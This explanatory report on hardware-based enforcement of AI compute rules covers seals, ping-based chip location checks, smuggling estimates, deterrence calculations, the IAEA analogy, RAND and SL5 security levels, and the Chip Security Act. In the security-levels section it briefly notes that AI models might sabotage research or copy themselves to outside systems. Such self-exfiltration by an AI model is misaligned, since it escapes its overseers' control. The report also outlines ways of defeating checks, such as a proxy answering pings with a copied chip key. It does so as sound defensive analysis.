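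Those seals protected things such as cargo and utility meters, and the attackers had practised beforehand. The results show that a regulator should not assume *s* is near 1 just because a seal looks sturdy, but they do not give a value of *s* for a purpose-built enclosure around an accelerator.

A regulator could measure sensitivity in a blind trial by giving inspectors a mixture of sound chips and chips that experts had altered. If inspectors caught 59 altered chips out of 59, the regulator could be 95% confident that the sensitivity was at least 95% against those methods of attack. To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate was below 1%, inspectors would have to check 299 sound chips without a false alarm. The regulator would have to add new attacks from time to time, since inspectors may be good at finding only the ones they have seen.

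Deception can also reduce the sensitivity of an inspection without anyone touching a seal. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two unrelated smuggling cases from March 2026 and lists "fake compliance audits" among the ways smugglers obtained American hardware. If the people being audited control what the auditor sees, each visit has a sensitivity close to zero, so more visits add little. The auditor would do better to choose a chip from an independent list and have it sign a fresh random number on the spot. An empty case could not produce that signature, but another machine with a copy of the chip's key could.

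Documents are also weak evidence of where chips have gone. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. No court has tested the accusation. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that a broker has pleaded guilty in a separate case over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers.

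Estimates of total smuggling give a rough idea of how much existing enforcement misses. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found evidence in indictments and news investigations of diverted or missing chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total smuggled to China was the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The known cases would make up about 45% of the total at the median estimate, nearly all of it at the low end of the range, and less than a fifth at the high end. Much of this evidence also emerged after the chips had gone, so it is little help in estimating the chance of stopping a shipment.

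### Location checks

Location verification is the closest of these mechanisms to wide use. A timed reply limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be there. A chip in Singapore should normally reply well within that limit. But a data centre 150 kilometres from the border of a forbidden country would have to reply within one millisecond, and an indirect cable route could make a chip that had not been moved miss the limit.

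*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, describes delay-based checks as the most promising method. They are much less precise than satellite positioning, but IAPS judges them harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls.

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online forum discussion, points out that network congestion causes false alarms. Repeating the measurement solves much of this problem with little loss of sensitivity. Congestion can only delay a reply, so the server can use the fastest of many. If 30% of an honest chip's replies arrive late, the chance that ten independent replies all do is about six in a million. Repetition does not help a chip that really is too far away, because its replies cannot travel faster than light. The measurements should be hours or days apart, because a single period of congestion can delay ten consecutive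 replies.

Missed detections are harder to fix. A timed reply shows that something holding the chip's key is near the server. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reports that Nvidia's software collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay, and signs the data with a certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-centre chip. If smugglers extract the chip's private key, they can leave a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. The reply would arrive on time with a valid signature, so more measurements would not reveal the deception.

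Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The idea is promising, but even a perfect score over 100 trials would be consistent with a 3% error rate, or 300 mistakes in a fleet of 10,000 chips. It also remains to be shown that an attacker cannot imitate a fingerprint.

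Quantum physics could eventually offer another way to verify a device's location. *Quantum states deployed in fight against GPS spoofing* (Wells, 2026) notes that conventional position checks "can be easily fooled". In an experiment described in *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (Help Net Security, 2026), physicists placed two trusted stations 195 metres apart and sent one of a pair of entangled photons to a device between them. Both stations also sent random numbers that determined how the device measured the photon. Attackers working together from other locations could not share the photon's information without disturbing it, and the disturbance would show up in the results. One of the physicists expects practical use to be more than a decade away. Even then, the method would prove only the position of the equipment that measures the photon, and somebody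 would still have to show that the AI chip was attached to it.

Regulators sometimes have to rely on weaker evidence, such as internet addresses. The Vanguard USA reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava found them through monitoring pages that the chips' operators had left open to the public. It cautioned that the chips could be elsewhere, with their traffic passing through China. A smuggler could also make a chip in China appear to be abroad by routing its traffic through another country.

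Timed checks also give a regulator no information about a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or shipping container. US authorities have partly addressed this problem by hiding tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location does not show who uses or controls it. A chip in Singapore might serve a US company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility argument is weaker now that Nvidia plans to require its software at specialised cloud providers outside the United States, and export enforcement does not need minute-by-minute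 tracking. The second argument is sound. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify, and a timed reply addresses only location.

### Detections per dollar

A 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares five ways of locating exported chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results.

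CSET requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that the US export control agency initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

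A simplified calculation with partly invented figures illustrates the advantage of ping-based checks. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips. IAPS estimates that a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $1 million, a system that caught 30% of the diverted chips would cost about $3,300 per detection. If an inspection visit costs $20,000 and covers 50 randomly chosen chips, it will find an average of 0.5 diverted chips, which works out to $40,000 per detection. The ping system costs less per detection because it checks every connected chip for almost no extra cost, while inspectors spend most of their time on chips that haven't been diverted.

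In this example, inspections would become the better value only if the ping system caught fewer than 2.5% of diverted chips. That could happen if smugglers learned to copy keys and sold the method to one another. CSET's ten million scenarios could all share an assumption, so its result is convincing only to the extent that they include smugglers who defeat the ping check on nearly every chip. Feldgoise himself says that the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

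Counting detections per dollar also treats all detections as equal. A late or missing reply gives investigators a lead, while an inspector who asks to see a chip and finds it gone has evidence for a prosecution. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that an early warning lets officials investigate faster even if the system is not fully secure.

CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine ping-based checks with small numbers of physical inspections. The sampling formula supports this. Suppose smugglers have moved 100 of a company's 10,000 chips abroad, and another 500 have stopped answering pings because they are broken or switched off. Inspectors who sample from the whole fleet need 228 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If they sample only from the 600 chips that gave no acceptable reply,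 they need about 14. Smuggled chips whose keys have been copied would not be among those 600, because a computer in the right place would answer for them. Inspectors should therefore still draw part of their sample from the chips that pass the ping check.

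## How required levels of security are chosen and defended

The level of security a regulator should require depends on what the adversary stands to gain or lose, what the tampering costs and how much harm a single success could do. A 90% chance of detecting tampering may therefore be more than the regulator needs against one adversary but too little against another.

### The deterrence argument

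Most arguments for accepting imperfect security rely on deterrence, which has three premises:

1. The adversary compares what it would gain by cheating with what it would lose if caught.
2. It knows roughly how likely it is to be caught.
3. It believes that the penalty would really follow.

If these hold, the adversary will not cheat when it expects cheating to leave it worse off. In the condition given earlier for covert adversaries, *p × C > G*, *C* is everything the adversary loses if it is detected. This can include both the gain from cheating, *G*, and an additional loss, *S*, such as a fine.

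Suppose detection forfeits the gain, for example because inspectors stop the training run and seize the model. The adversary keeps *G* with probability *1 − p* and loses *S* with probability *p*, so cheating stops paying when

*(1 − p) × G < p × S*, or *p > G/(G + S)*

If the adversary keeps the gain even when caught, cheating stops paying when

*G < p × S*, or *p > G/S*

When *S* is below *G*, this would require a probability above 1, so no chance of detection deters.

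Whether the adversary keeps the gain depends largely on timing. If inspectors stop a run halfway, they leave an unfinished model. If they discover it a month after it ended, the adversary may already have hidden copies of the finished weights. If *q* is the fraction of detections that come early enough to forfeit the gain, the condition becomes

*p > G/(q × G + S)*

The table applies this to three invented cases. The company with a heavy penalty is the one from the earlier example, which values a forbidden run at $200 million and would lose $2 billion in fines and licences. The second company also values the run at $200 million, but faces only a fine of 3% of its $2 billion annual turnover, the usual maximum under the EU AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. The state values a decisive lead in AI at five times what sanctions would cost it.

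| Adversary | *G* | *S* | Required *p* if all detections are early | If half are early | If none are early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, heavy penalty | $200 million | $2 billion | 9.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Company, capped fine | $200 million | $60 million | 77% | Impossible | Impossible |
| State seeking a lead | 100 units | 20 units | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |

Early detection makes little difference to the company with a heavy penalty. For the other two, it determines whether inspections can deter at all.

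False alarms also raise the required probability, because a company that regulators might punish anyway has less reason to comply. If honest companies have a chance *f* of receiving the same penalty by mistake, *p* must exceed *(G + f × S)/(G + S)*. With *f* at 5%, the requirement for the company facing a heavy penalty rises from 9.1% to 13.6%.

### Testing the premises on a company and a state

Penalties on a company may not deter the executive who orders the tampering, who may collect a bonus and leave before anyone discovers it. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. If a start-up has only $300 million, a $2 billion penalty deters it no more than a $300 million one, and the required probability rises from 9.1% to 40%. Making executives personally liable would help with both problems.

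A state that carefully weighs the gain from cheating against the penalty may still cheat if its leaders suspect that a rival is running a secret project. Complying could then mean losing the race, so the gain from cheating includes avoiding that loss. In the example, a suspicion that doubled *G* to 200 units would raise the required probability from 83% to 91%. Inspections of the rival can therefore make a state easier to deter by reducing its fear of falling behind.

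The adversary decides whether to cheat based on what it believes its chance of detection to be, which may differ from the true chance. A company facing a 20% chance might cheat because its engineers have convinced it that the chance is 5%. Inspectors might then catch the company without having deterred it. A regulator can correct such overconfidence by publishing how often inspectors find altered chips in blind trials, as long as it does not reveal which alterations they miss. A state's intelligence service, by contrast, may learn the inspectors' schedule and so know that the state's chance of being caught is lower than the inspectors think.

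The formula also treats the penalty and the chance of detection as close substitutes, but people may not respond to them equally. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. That research concerns individuals, so it applies better to a company's executives than to governments. It is still a reason not to compensate for weak inspections with larger fines.

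Penalties are often less certain than the law suggests. A court may reduce a fine years later, or a government may spare a company it considers important to the national economy. If the $2 billion penalty follows in only one case in four, its expected value is $500 million and the required probability rises to 29%. Punishing a state is even harder, because governments that impose sanctions must accept losses to their own trade, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself or an ally. With a one-in-four chance of sanctions, the state in the example would stop cheating only if it expected at least a 95% chance of early detection.

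Deterrence is a sound basis for regulating a solvent company with a great deal to lose, even if inspections are mediocre, but it is poorly suited to restraining a state that thinks one training run could decide its future. A regulator gets more from stopping that state's run early, or from reducing its fear of its rivals, than from adding sanctions that may never be imposed.

### The "secure enough" standard

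Petrie and Aarne argue that a hardware mechanism is secure enough if circumventing it costs more than it is worth "for most actors in most circumstances", even if it cannot withstand every possible attack. They propose making tampering harder with technical measures such as seals and self-disabling enclosures, and easier to discover through intelligence work, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

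The inequality can include both. If the tampering costs *A*, whether or not it succeeds, and detection forfeits the gain, cheating stops paying when

*p > (G − A)/(G + S)*

Better hardware is most valuable where penalties are weak. In the earlier cost example, a physical attack on 1,000 accelerators cost $22 million. This lowers the required chance of detection only from 9.1% to 8.1% for the company facing a heavy penalty, but from 77% to 68% for the company whose fine is capped. Hardening the chips until the attack cost $150 million would lower the required chance for the company with the capped fine to 19%, and above $200 million no inspections would be necessary.

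A mechanism must also not cost honest users too much. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an increase in data-centre costs of 1% to 2% is acceptable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if there is high-level support. Counting only the chips, at $30,000 per accelerator, a 5% increase would pay for $1,500 of protection each, and a regulator who requires more expensive protection would have to persuade someone to pay for it.

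Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, claiming that impromptu inspections made it harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to violate the treaty secretly. The convention is a bad example, and is better evidence of what happens when a treaty has no means of verification. It opened for signature in 1972 and has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. American, British and Russian officials did visit one another's sites, but in the early 1990s and under separate arrangements.

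Under Ansari's standard, circumvention should cost commercial and non-state actors more than compliance, while an attack by a state should leave evidence. Treating states separately is sensible because no realistic attack cost would deter a rich one, but both requirements need more detail before a regulator can apply them.

Requiring tampering to cost more than compliance works well for a licence fee. If the fee is $1 million and tampering costs $5 million, the company pays the fee. But when the rule forbids a training run, complying costs the company the whole value of the run. A regulator who compared the $22 million attack only with the paperwork and monitoring costs of compliance would wrongly conclude that the cap was safe from a company that valued the run at $200 million.

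Ansari's standard for states also has to include a probability of detection, because a state can leave evidence of tampering without being caught. A cut in a chip's casing matters only if an inspector examines that chip, recognises the cut and reports it to governments that are willing to act. Two mechanisms could both meet the standard even if inspectors had a 5% chance of finding the evidence with one and a 90% chance with the other.

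### When one violation is too many

The main objection to "secure enough" is that it tolerates exceptions. If a single forbidden run could produce a catastrophe, it is little comfort that most actors obey the rule most of the time. Suppose 20 companies and states are capable of such a run, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of completing one undetected. The chance of at least one in ten years is

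*1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%*

One reply is that perfect security is unavailable, so the choice is between partial protection and none. A mechanism that reduced each actor's yearly chance to 0.2% would cut the ten-year chance of catastrophe to 33%. That is a large improvement, but a one-in-three chance is hard to call adequate. Partial protection can also do harm if people mistake it for full protection. Ansari warns that policies that ignore how adversaries behave may create a false sense of security and delay the development of stronger alternatives.

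A safety margin is a more practical answer. If the danger begins at 10²⁶ operations, a cap of 10²⁵ gives inspectors more time. On the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a violator would pass the cap after 29 days and reach the dangerous level after 290. However, the lower cap also covers more harmless work. Ansari cites Puri's warning that simply lowering thresholds far enough to catch attacks from very small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

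Governments can also try to make violations impossible rather than just deter them. An off-switch inside the chip reduces the reliance on deterrence because it does not depend on whether the owner fears sanctions. But it does not guarantee that no violation occurs, since nobody has shown that such a switch would withstand a state trying to disable it on thousands of chips. The body that controls the switch can also abuse it.

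Some critics would dispute that any single run is intolerable. Ansari quotes Hooker's argument that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes it difficult to say that a run using a particular number of operations would be catastrophic. This doesn't settle the question, because uncertainty about a catastrophe is also a reason for caution. But it means that the required level of security depends partly on a judgement about harm, which can't be made by testing seals or chips.

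The objection is valid against a single standard for every rule. The standard "most actors in most circumstances" is adequate for licence fees and for export controls, where the harm grows with the number of smuggled chips and officials can tolerate some losses. When a rule prohibits something that must not happen even once, a regulator should require a safety margin below the dangerous level, early detection and a physical barrier, and should admit that some risk remains.

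### How the IAEA sets its goals

Nuclear inspectors have had to choose numbers of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines its basic unit, the significant quantity, as the approximate amount of material from which someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses during manufacturing, so it is not the minimum that a bomb needs.

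The agency combines this quantity with the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a weapon. The agency's traditional timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, roughly follow the conversion time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
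| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The third number is the detection probability. Inspectors have traditionally planned their sampling around three levels: 90% (high), 50% (medium) and 20% (low). They use the higher levels for more sensitive material. In the glossary's example, inspectors count all the fresh fuel and have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects, such as a missing or dummy item.

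The official rationale for the conversion times is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary factories, tested its processes with substitute materials and prepared all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a further assumption, that the state has planned the diversion to minimise the risk of discovery until it has made at least one device. The inspection criteria of 1988 to 1995 applied this reasoning to every state, on the premise that inspectors could not rule out the necessary capabilities in any of them.

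The agency has since moved towards plans for individual states. Its analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could acquire a significant quantity and set a performance target for detecting each step. They do not judge whether the state intends to acquire it. Where the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can inspect some facilities less intensively. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the older detection goals have not changed, but the agency no longer applies them universally.

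Critics regard the numbers as conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore says any change is politically charged because the agency is chronically underfunded. The uranium values date from the agency's first glossary in 1980.

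The timeliness goals contain a similar compromise. If a state could turn stolen plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, inspectors who meet a one-month goal might arrive about three weeks too late. There is also no physical reason to require a 90% detection probability rather than 85% or 95%.

Measurement errors can also make a goal unattainable. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. Inspectors who relied on the accounts alone could detect a loss with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate only if it were at least about 3.3 times the standard error. That is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The agency would need cameras, seals and other evidence to detect a smaller diversion.

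A convention can still be useful. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by Miller, who thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria. He believed this would protect the credibility of international inspections and push states to guard their own material strictly enough to deter thieves. Roberts likewise argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that nobody can judge whether the IAEA is heading for failure unless it has clear and transparent standards.

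An agency can find out that it is missing its target if it has published a number, but not if it has only promised "effective" inspections. The number becomes a problem when the agency keeps it because revising it would be expensive. The agency should then say openly that the number reflects its budget as well as the danger.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

An AI regulator could copy the structure of these goals. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would replace the significant quantity, and the length of the run would set the time allowed for detection. There is little equivalent to conversion time, the interval between the theft of nuclear material and a finished weapon, because a trained model can be ready to use almost immediately. Inspectors therefore need to find the violation during training.

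Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in some respects, because each accelerator has a serial number and an inspector can count 10,000 of them without measurement error. Recorded computation is more like the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Suppose the counters on the hypothetical cluster record a year's work, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, with a standard error of 1%. By the same reasoning as for the plant, the smallest hidden total that inspectors could reliably detect is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the cap. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that minimum would be 4 × 10²⁵, enough for four forbidden runs. A regulator who keeps the same cap as clusters grow will need more accurate counters.

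Ansari lists several differences that favour nuclear inspectors. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can find it, whereas a smuggled accelerator looks like other electronics. Thieves can copy model weights, which is impossible with plutonium. The nuclear regime also took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is developing much faster.

Another difference is that the capability developers can get from a given amount of computation changes over time, whereas the physical properties of plutonium do not. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues have proposed raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations so that it still covers only the most advanced systems. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

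If the computation needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a run that took 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. The hypothetical cluster could complete it in under four days instead of 29. Inspectors would have an eighth of the time to find it, even if every seal and counter worked as well as before. A compute threshold can therefore become wrong soon after it is set, even if it was right at first, whereas a regulator can keep a nuclear threshold for 45 years and debate only whether it was right at the start.

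### Security levels at AI companies

RAND's five security levels are the most common reference point for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to one of its attacker tiers.

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
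| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attacks each level covers. At SL5, a system need only plausibly stop most of them, because people outside government know so little about such operations. RAND doesn't specify how many attempts a system must withstand, so a company that meets SL4 could still have its model weights stolen if a state tried often enough.

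Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the highest level, SL5, into detailed requirements. They published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier whose members include security staff from AI companies. They justify this level of security by how valuable the target is. Their main case is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth a great deal to a rival state even if the company never sold access to them.

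The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, because a company cannot add a shielded building or a new chip feature after it discovers the need. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Among other things, the draft calls for:

- a network with no connection to the outside world
- isolated areas for the weights, with a physical limit on how much data can leave
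- two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites
- approval by two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models
- accelerators that protect their own memory and resist tampering.

Today's accelerators do not meet the last requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. They also note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, the type of protection that TEE.fail broke.

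The draft also identifies problems that may put SL5 out of reach for a private company. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. If the links are unsafe, companies may have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which could make training across several sites impractical. This revision contains no measures specific to AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, although some defences against spies would also work against them.

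AI companies generally aim lower. The details below come from their 2025 policies, which they revise often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 sets a security standard, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, a small number of non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders with sophisticated access.

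Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with such weapons or with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. It presents these as minimum levels for the whole industry, since one company's precautions achieve less if its rivals' models are easy to steal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists controls companies should have, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but does not name the tier of attacker they must defeat.

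Anthropic's exclusion of the most capable states is reasonable for the danger that triggers the standard, because those states already have experts who can make weapons. The exclusion would be much harder to defend for a model that could automate AI research, because a leading state would badly want one. For such a model, Google DeepMind recommends SL4, while Thiergart and colleagues call for SL5. The difference matters because SL4 does not cover states' top-priority operations, and such a model is an obvious target for one.

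None of these standards is suitable as it stands for an enforcement mechanism, which may have to resist tampering by the company that owns the chips. Under the SL5 draft, for example, the organisation decides which models need protection, and its own chief security officer or site manager accredits the building. A regulator could reuse many of the technical requirements but would have to give both decisions to somebody outside the company.

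### The Chip Security Act's standard

The Chip Security Act sets a standard of effort, requiring security to the "maximum extent practicable". Eastland reports that the bill would direct the US Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from being diverted to countries such as China.

The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act by November 2026. Eastland cites unnamed people who said that the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package, and that negotiators had made only minimal changes. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor passed the package, but the act was likely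 to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

US environmental law shows how such a standard can work. The Clean Water Act requires cities to reduce pollution from storm drains to the "maximum extent practicable". The Environmental Protection Agency deliberately did not define the phrase precisely, so that permits could suit local conditions, and in 2016 it required the permits to contain clear, specific and measurable terms. The Commerce Department could similarly set numerical targets in its regulations and tighten them as technology improves.

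Without such targets, the phrase does not specify an adversary or an acceptable failure rate. A company could do everything practicable and still miss most of the smuggling. Suppose the best practicable check finds 30% of diverted chips. The deterrence inequality then implies that a smuggler who would forfeit the profit when caught stops only if the additional penalty is more than 2.3 times that profit. If the profit is $20,000 per chip, the penalty would have to exceed about $47,000 for each chip found. A regulator cannot calculate this penalty from the word "practicable" because the calculation requires a detection rate.

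Judgments of what is practicable also depend heavily on what the regulated companies disclose. Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet Nvidia announced its own requirement for location software days before the agreement in Congress. The company knows more than the government about what its chips can do, and a strict rule could reduce its sales. Officials should therefore test practicability independently, for example by commissioning prototypes from firms that do not sell the chips.

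Even so, a standard of effort has an advantage over a fixed number. If Congress had written a particular detection rate into the law in 2026, it might have chosen one that no product could reach, or one that became too easy within a year. The statute should require the maximum practicable effort, and the regulator should publish and regularly revise the numbers that satisfy it.

### What a justified threshold has to state

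A required level of security can be checked and challenged only if it specifies the adversary, the violation, the period, the confidence and the date of review. The table shows how a regulator might specify these for the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A solvent company that owns the cluster, acts covertly, can spend $50 million on tampering and uses the best AI tools available at the date of the assessment |
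| Violation | A hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations on at least 1,000 altered accelerators |
| Period | Before the run is complete: 290 days on 1,000 accelerators, or 29 days on all 10,000 |
| Confidence | At least a 50% chance of detection, and at most a 1% chance per year of penalising an honest company |
| Review | After 12 months, or immediately if somebody publishes a relevant attack |

The required 50% chance of detection follows from the earlier calculations. A company that expects to gain $200 million, and sees a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion penalty, stops cheating when it believes its chance of being caught is above 29%. If companies tend to underestimate that chance by 40%, they would estimate a true probability of 50% as 30%, just above the threshold. If a check finds every altered chip it examines, inspectors could reach 50% by sampling only seven accelerators.

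Someone who disagrees with the requirement can now say which part of it is wrong. One critic may argue that the company would value the run at $1 billion, which would raise the required probability to 67% before any allowance for overconfidence. Another may argue that the adversary should be a state, in which case even the highest achievable rate of inspection may not be enough. A third may accept the choice of adversary but argue that one hidden run would do so much harm that the regulator should also require a hardware block.

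The confidence figure needs supporting evidence as well as a calculation. If inspectors find all ten altered chips in a blind trial, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), so the regulator should publish the trial's size and the kinds of attack it included along with the result.

A review date is useful only if the regulator has decided beforehand what will follow a bad result. Before approving the chips, it could announce that a failed review will lead to more frequent inspections within a month, a lower limit on cluster size within three months, and a ban on new installations if the manufacturer has not fixed the weakness within a year. Otherwise, the owner of 10,000 accelerators will have a strong argument that replacing them is too expensive, and the old threshold will stay in force for the same reason the 8 kg figure has.
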